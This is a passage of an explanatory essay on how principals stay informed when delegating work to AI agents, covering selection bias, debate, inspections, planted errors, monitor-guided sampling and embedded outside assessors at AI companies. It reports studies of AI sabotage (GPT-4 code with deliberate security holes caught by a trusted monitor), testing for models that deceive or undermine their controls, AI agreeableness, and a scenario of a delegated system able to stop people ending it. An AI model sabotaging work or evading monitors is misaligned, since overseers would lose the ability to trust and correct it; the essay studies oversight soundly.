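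In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Christiano argued that large-scale delegation eventually becomes impossible to reverse. He imagined people handing their work to the equivalent of 100 billion employees. By then there would be no other way to get the work done, the system would be powerful enough to stop anyone who tried to end the arrangement, and almost everyone doing anything in the world would want it to continue. Most of this is speculation about systems far more independent than today's. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. By that standard, a company that could retrain its staff in two years has a serious but not permanent problem.

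### The principals nobody remembers

Any lesson from history also depends on which principals left a record. Suppose that 1,000 rulers delegated heavily, another 1,000 managed affairs closely themselves, and 5% of each group met with disaster, so delegation made no difference. If historians write about 80% of the disasters but only 5% of the uneventful reigns, a reader who looks up the delegators will find about 40 disasters and 48 quiet reigns, and may conclude that nearly half of all rulers who trusted their ministers met with disaster.

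The modern cases have the same bias in a stronger form. Public inquiries examined the Nimrod, Barings and Horizon because something had gone badly wrong, and an inquiry that can demand documents will nearly always find warnings that somebody ignored. Nobody holds an inquiry into the thousands of organisations where people ignored similar warnings and nothing happened, so it is hard to tell how much a given warning meant.

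Many rulers also lost power for reasons unrelated to what they knew. The late Merovingians were often children and had little land to pay for soldiers. A study that counted every fallen king as badly informed would find a link between ignorance and losing power even if none existed.

A fair sample would start with a list chosen without regard to outcome, such as every company on a stock exchange in a given year or every head of a government agency over several decades. For each principal, researchers would record how much they delegated, who controlled their information, whether they had an independent source and how well they could do the work themselves. They would also record wars, money, age and other factors that might decide the outcome. People who don't know the outcome should do the scoring, since knowing that a man's bank later collapsed makes it easy to find signs that he had lost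 sight of its business.

The sample would have to be large. If 5% of attentive principals and 10% of inattentive ones met with disaster, researchers would need about 430 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Qing dynasty had only about a dozen emperors, but there are enough companies and public offices. Decarolis and colleagues showed that such work is possible in their study of US federal contracts, which compared many offices rather than picking out the scandals.

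Measuring what the principals knew at the time would be the hardest part. Minutes and letters record what people received and what they decided, but much less often what they understood. Researchers could compare the forecasts that principals wrote down with what happened next. With living principals, they could do better by questioning them without warning, as Endsley did with pilots.

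## Ways to keep the principal informed, and what they cost

A study of that size would take years, and people are delegating work now. Most of the safeguards they could use are much older than AI. Presidents, parliaments, nuclear regulators, airlines and airport security agencies have all tried to stop overseers from losing touch, with mixed results.

### Advisers who compete

President Franklin Roosevelt gave his subordinates incomplete powers and overlapping responsibilities, so that they brought their quarrels to him, according to the historian Arthur Schlesinger's *The Coming of the New Deal* (1958). One aide told the political scientist Richard Neustadt, for *Presidential Power* (1960), that Roosevelt would send him to investigate some complicated matter. When the aide came back, Roosevelt already knew the story, along with something the aide had missed. Roosevelt rarely said where he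 had heard it. After one or two such meetings, the aide became very careful with his facts.

Roosevelt could check only a few reports this way, but his staff never knew which ones. As governor of New York, he also had his wife, Eleanor, inspect state institutions for him. She recalled in *This I Remember* (1949) that at first she told him what was on the menu. He asked whether the inmates were really getting that food, so she learned to look in the cooking pots.

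All this took a lot of the president's time, and his subordinates spent time fighting one another. Harold Ickes and Harry Hopkins, who ran rival public works programmes, feuded for years over money. A president with a worse memory or less taste for gossip might have learned little from the quarrels.

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George proposed a more orderly version. Advisers who disagree argue in front of the president before he decides, and a neutral official makes sure that each serious option has a capable advocate. George thought this would work only if the advisers had roughly equal information, staff and skill, if the president took part, and if there was time for a proper argument. Otherwise, an adviser who holds most of the facts will win regardless of the merits.

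The advisers must also make different mistakes. Suppose two advisers each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, the second will disagree with nine in ten of the first one's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, as Begin and colleagues measured between copies of one small model, the second will disagree with fewer than three in ten.

Asking someone to disagree is a poor substitute for finding someone who does. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups had more original thoughts after hearing someone who really held the minority view than after hearing someone play devil's advocate. A principal who tells one AI to attack another's plan may have the same problem, though the finding may not apply to AI.

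Researchers have directly tested competition between AI advisers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a wider range of tasks with weaker models as judges. Debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but the results were mixed on other tasks. In the first experiment, the debaters could quote from the story and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. A supervisor who couldn't check facts this way would probably gain less.

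### Inspections and complaints

Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz's *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) describes two ways for a legislature to watch government agencies. In a *police patrol*, members of Congress examine a sample of an agency's work for problems. With *fire alarms*, members set up rules that let citizens and interest groups inspect decisions, complain and seek a remedy, and members respond when complaints arrive. Scholars had accused Congress of neglecting oversight. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that members sensibly preferred fire alarms, which took little of their time and drew attention to problems that voters cared about.

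Outsiders can warn a principal only if they notice the problem, can reach the principal and are believed. Airline pilots could not warn anyone about Boeing's MCAS software before the first crash, because Boeing had left it out of their manual. Postmasters noticed that the Horizon accounting system was showing losses that did not exist, but the Post Office treated many of them as thieves. Someone also has to keep the channel to the principal direct. The Qing emperors' private letters stopped bypassing officials once clerks began to summarise them.

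A principal who relies on alarms hears only about what has gone wrong. Inspections also show her what ordinary work looks like, which makes it easier to recognise something odd.

Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) reports an experiment that compared government audits with oversight by villagers in 608 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate what each should have cost, and compared this with what officials claimed to have spent. Auditors normally visited about 4% of such projects. When villages were told in advance that auditors would come, the share of money that went missing fell by about 8 percentage points. Encouraging villagers to attend meetings and question the officials had little effect on average. Villagers did better at preventing the theft of wages, which they would have noticed themselves,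 than the theft of building materials.

The audits reduced theft but did not end it, even when every village expected one. The experiment also measured how officials behaved when they knew someone would check. The prospect of inspection can't deter an AI agent from making an honest mistake, so inspecting its work helps in that case only if the inspector finds the mistake.

### Keeping some of the work

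In May 1998 a mechanical digger cut a power cable at Dounreay, a nuclear site in the north of Scotland, and part of the site lost its normal electricity supply. British safety regulators then audited the operator, the UK Atomic Energy Authority, and made 143 recommendations. They concluded that four years of reorganisation and contracting out had so weakened its management and technical staff that it was not in a good position to decommission the site.

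Regulators added a condition to the licences of British nuclear sites to prevent operators from losing their in-house expertise. An operator must keep enough suitable staff, and must assess how a reorganisation could affect safety before carrying it out. The regulator can order the operator to stop the reorganisation. Operators therefore have to count their experts while they still have them, when keeping one is much cheaper than rebuilding a department, as the US Coast Guard had to do after its Deepwater procurement programme.

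Under the rule, it is easier to check that posts are filled than that the people in them are capable. An operator's organisation chart may list many qualified engineers without showing whether any of them still does engineering work. Nobody knows how many accidents the rule has prevented, because serious nuclear accidents are too rare for a comparison.

A software company could write a similar rule for its AI agents. Before delegating a type of work, it would name the people who can judge the results and the part of the work they would keep doing. The choice of work matters because an engineer who traces one difficult fault a week will probably keep more of the judgement she needs than one who writes routine functions.

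### Practice without the machine

In a 2013 safety alert, the Federal Aviation Administration told US airlines that pilots were making more errors when flying by hand, and encouraged airlines to let them fly manually more often in suitable conditions. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* similarly proposes that employers require office workers to regularly work without AI, comparing them with pilots, who "must regularly fly without autopilot".

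Aviation is less strict than the comparison suggests. US pilots must fly some manoeuvres by hand in simulator training, but the Federal Aviation Administration's 2013 alert only recommended hand flying on ordinary flights. In 2016 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA could not tell how often airline pilots flew by hand.

There is fairly good evidence that recent practice matters. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a simulator approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less precise than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. The study didn't randomly assign pilots to routes, so other differences between them may have contributed.

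Practice also has to exercise the skill that is fading. For the pilots in the study by Casner and colleagues, that was keeping track of the flight more than flying by hand. A pilot who flies by hand while following the route on a map display practises the more durable skill. Similarly, a programmer who writes a small function unaided once a week may remember the syntax but not get better at seeing how a large system could fail.

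Doing some tasks by hand for practice adds more time when the agent is faster. Suppose a team has 100 tasks that each take an hour by hand. If an agent halves the time, delegating everything takes 50 hours, and doing a fifth of the tasks by hand raises the total to 60. If the agent is ten times as fast as a person, delegating everything takes 10 hours, and doing a fifth by hand raises the total to 28. A manager who would accept the first increase might well refuse the second, although the engineers need the practice just as much. Doing one task in 50 by hand would bring the total to only 11.8 hours, but nobody knows whether so little practice is enough. In the simulation by Park, Kim and Han, even doing a fifth of the tasks by hand slowed the decline without stopping it.

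### Planted errors

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), in which volunteers looked for tools among other objects in images loosely modelled on X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did, although the tools were just as easy to see.

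Airports try to counteract this with *threat image projection*. The X-ray machine occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag. When the screener spots it and presses a button, the machine reveals that the threat was fake. This makes threats seem more common, gives screeners immediate feedback and lets managers count the misses. In later experiments, published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people find rare ones afterwards. Telling people to slow down did not help much.

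These results support using planted errors to restore attention, and planted errors are even better for measuring it. But good scores on them can mislead. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover government testers had carried fake weapons or explosives past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, although the airports had used projected threats for years. Those threats are images on an X-ray screen, so they can't test how well an officer pats someone down. In one of the undercover tests, a scanner raised the alarm, but the officer who then searched the tester missed a fake bomb taped to his back.

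Programmers have used planted faults since the 1970s to estimate how many real ones remain. If a reviewer finds 15 of 20 planted faults, she is catching about 75%. If she also finds 30 real faults, there were probably about 40, and 10 are left. But this assumes that the real faults are no harder to find than the planted ones. If she catches only 30% of real faults, there were about 100, and 70 are left. Whoever plants the faults must therefore copy the kind that reviewers miss, which are the hardest to collect. They also have to remove every planted fault before the code goes into use.

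### How many outputs to check

Suppose 1% of an agent's outputs hide a serious fault, and a supervisor checks some at random. If she recognises every fault she sees, the chance that she finds no faults in n outputs is 0.99ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, she has to check 299 outputs. If she recognises only half of the faults, each check has a 0.5% chance of finding one, so she has to check 598.

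Lost skill usually makes a reviewer slower as well. If the engineer's checks took 50 minutes instead of 30 and caught only three faults in four, the engineer would have to check 398 outputs instead of 299, which would take about 330 hours instead of about 150.

She may not realise that she needs to check more outputs. A reviewer who recognises half of the faults, but believes she recognises all of them, has only a 78% chance of finding one in 299 outputs. If she finds none, she will be more reassured than she should be. Planting errors for her to find could correct her belief. If she found 10 of 20, her true recognition rate would probably lie somewhere between 30% and 70%, which is imprecise but enough to show that 299 checks are too few.

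A good automated monitor can greatly reduce the number of outputs a reviewer must check. If 1% of all outputs are faulty, and the tenth that the monitor rates most suspicious contains 80% of the faults, then 8% of that tenth are faulty. A perfect reviewer needs to check only 36 of them to have a 95% chance of finding a fault, and a reviewer who recognises half of the faults needs to check 74. *AI Control* (2023), by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, tested this idea on programs written by GPT-4, some of which contained deliberate security holes. A weaker model that the researchers trusted chose which programs an expert should check. This caught far more of the sabotage than the same amount of checking at random. But the researchers assumed that the expert would recognise every hole, and that assumption fails when a supervisor's skill has faded.

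A supervisor who reads only what the monitor picks out will never see the other 20% of the faults. She still needs to check some of the remaining outputs at random, partly to find out what the monitor misses.

### Proposals for supervising AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to help people supervise agents. They draw on research from several fields and propose some new measures, but they did not test the list on such supervisors. Many items adapt the older safeguards. Workers would regularly do tasks unaided, rotate between AI-assisted and unassisted work, and take compulsory breaks. Supervisors would be tested with planted errors, and those who missed some could have to rest or retrain. Nobody would oversee an agent if they stood to gain from having its work approved.

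Other measures slow people down before they decide. A supervisor might have to write down her own view before seeing the agent's, wait to see it, or answer a question such as what evidence would change her mind. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested such measures in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to make meals healthier by swapping ingredients, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. People who had to decide first, wait or ask for the suggestion accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw it straight away with an explanation. They still accepted some, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most.

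Delays don't help much if they apply to every request, because people will learn to click through them. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, suggests matching the amount of control to the task. An agent can draft an email freely, since someone can delete the draft, but it should face stricter limits before it sends an email or deletes a database. The paper also distinguishes tasks by how easily someone can verify the result. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but open-ended research needs either expensive supervision or an agent that has earned a lot of trust.

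This saves attention for the decisions that matter most. An engineer who approves five irreversible actions a day can think about each one, which she could not do with 200 requests. But she knows less about the other 195 actions, which the agent now takes without asking. She would need another way to keep up with them, such as the batch reviews that Mitchell and colleagues suggest, in which the agent finishes a piece of work and presents all the changes together.

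The Google DeepMind paper asks how many agents an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. It doesn't give a number, but notes that for human managers the answer depends on the task and on how serious a mistake would be. A company could measure this for its own staff by planting errors in the agents' work and raising the number of agents per supervisor from two to five to ten, to see when supervisors start to miss more of the errors.

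The paper also recommends that agents question unclear instructions instead of carrying out any instruction that breaks no rule. A good human subordinate does this, and it could catch many misunderstandings early. But it relies on the adviser to notice that the principal has misunderstood something, so it can't replace an independent channel. The paper also notes that AI models tend to be too agreeable.

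Mitchell and colleagues also propose monitoring the supervisors. If review times fall while approval rates stay the same, people may have stopped paying attention, but they may also have got better at the job, or the agent may have improved. Planted errors can separate inattention from the other explanations, because an attentive reviewer will still find them. One of the less demanding proposals is to compare an agent's summaries with the raw logs of what it did.

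### Outside assessors inside AI companies

The public and its governments are also principals of a sort, and they know much less about advanced AI than the companies that build it. Until recently, outside testers often received a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this is too late because a model may do serious harm while only the company's staff are using it. The danger also depends on the company's monitors and procedures, which testers cannot learn about from the model alone.

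In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The company says evaluators need expertise and independence, and that independence rules out owning shares in the company they assess. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, the six METR staff have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive details.

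METR's reviews had already proved useful. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on the dangers of automated AI research in an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research also gave outsiders information they could not have found themselves. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the report expressed less certainty and described a higher figure as plausible. METR had read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. In November, most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3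 times as fast would not have surprised them.

Anthropic's redactions meant that readers had to take much of this on trust, although METR had the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. When the chair of the House of Commons business committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called it a trade-off. The committee therefore has to rely on METR's judgement of evidence that Anthropic supplies.

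OpenAI's programme is narrower. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models undermine the controls on them, with access limited to an agreed scope. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the choice of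 assessors and OpenAI's decision to let them in voluntarily.

Apollo Research had insisted on the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under. By early December it was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. If Apollo had not had that right, readers of an inconclusive report might have assumed that it had looked everywhere and found nothing.

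Both companies chose their own assessors. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied a similar arrangement in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013). Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported figures just under the legal limit. The researchers randomly chose a group of factories, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

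AI assessors may behave much better than the Gujarat auditors did under the same arrangement, because the auditors were selling a cheap certificate, while METR's reputation depends on being right. But a group that displeases a company could still lose its access. The repeated measurements would also be hard to replicate, because a second team would need to see the same confidential evidence. And assessors who share an office with a company's staff for months may come to share the staff's outlook, as Kwak feared regulators would. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts, but these address assessors' interests more than their outlook.

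### What has been tested, and why people resist it

| Safeguard | What it counters | Evidence | Status for AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing advisers | Errors and omissions by one adviser | Debate experiments | Tested, with mixed results |
| Targeted inspection | Faults in outputs that nobody reads | Experiment on sabotaged code | Tested with an imaginary perfect expert |
| Random inspection | False reports | Indonesian road audits | Mostly borrowed |
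| Complaints | Problems the principal isn't looking for | Weak effect in Indonesian villages | Mostly borrowed |
| Work kept in-house | Loss of experts | Inquiries after failures | Borrowed |
| Unaided practice | Fading skill | Comparisons of pilots | Borrowed, apart from simulations |
| Planted errors | Fading attention | Visual search experiments | Borrowed |
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Unthinking acceptance | Experiment with 199 people | Tested on a simple task |
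| Embedded assessors | Outsiders' ignorance of a company | METR's early reviews | In use since 2026, too new to judge |

The tests on AI work were mostly short. They show that a safeguard can improve decisions made during the test, but not that it keeps a supervisor competent for years.

People who use these safeguards every day have good reasons to dislike them. Delays are annoying when the AI is nearly always right, and planted errors can feel like a trap. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring how carefully people review is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the data to judge staff. Reviewers might then concentrate on whatever the company measures, for example by learning to recognise planted errors if a bonus depended on finding them.

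Managers see the slower work and lower output immediately, while the benefit is preventing a disaster that might never have happened anyway. A company that spends a tenth of its engineers' time on practice will look less efficient than a rival that spends none, perhaps for years. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rewarding good oversight instead of setting productivity targets that discourage careful review. To do that, managers must be able to tell good oversight from bad, and those who have delegated the work for long enough may have lost that ability.
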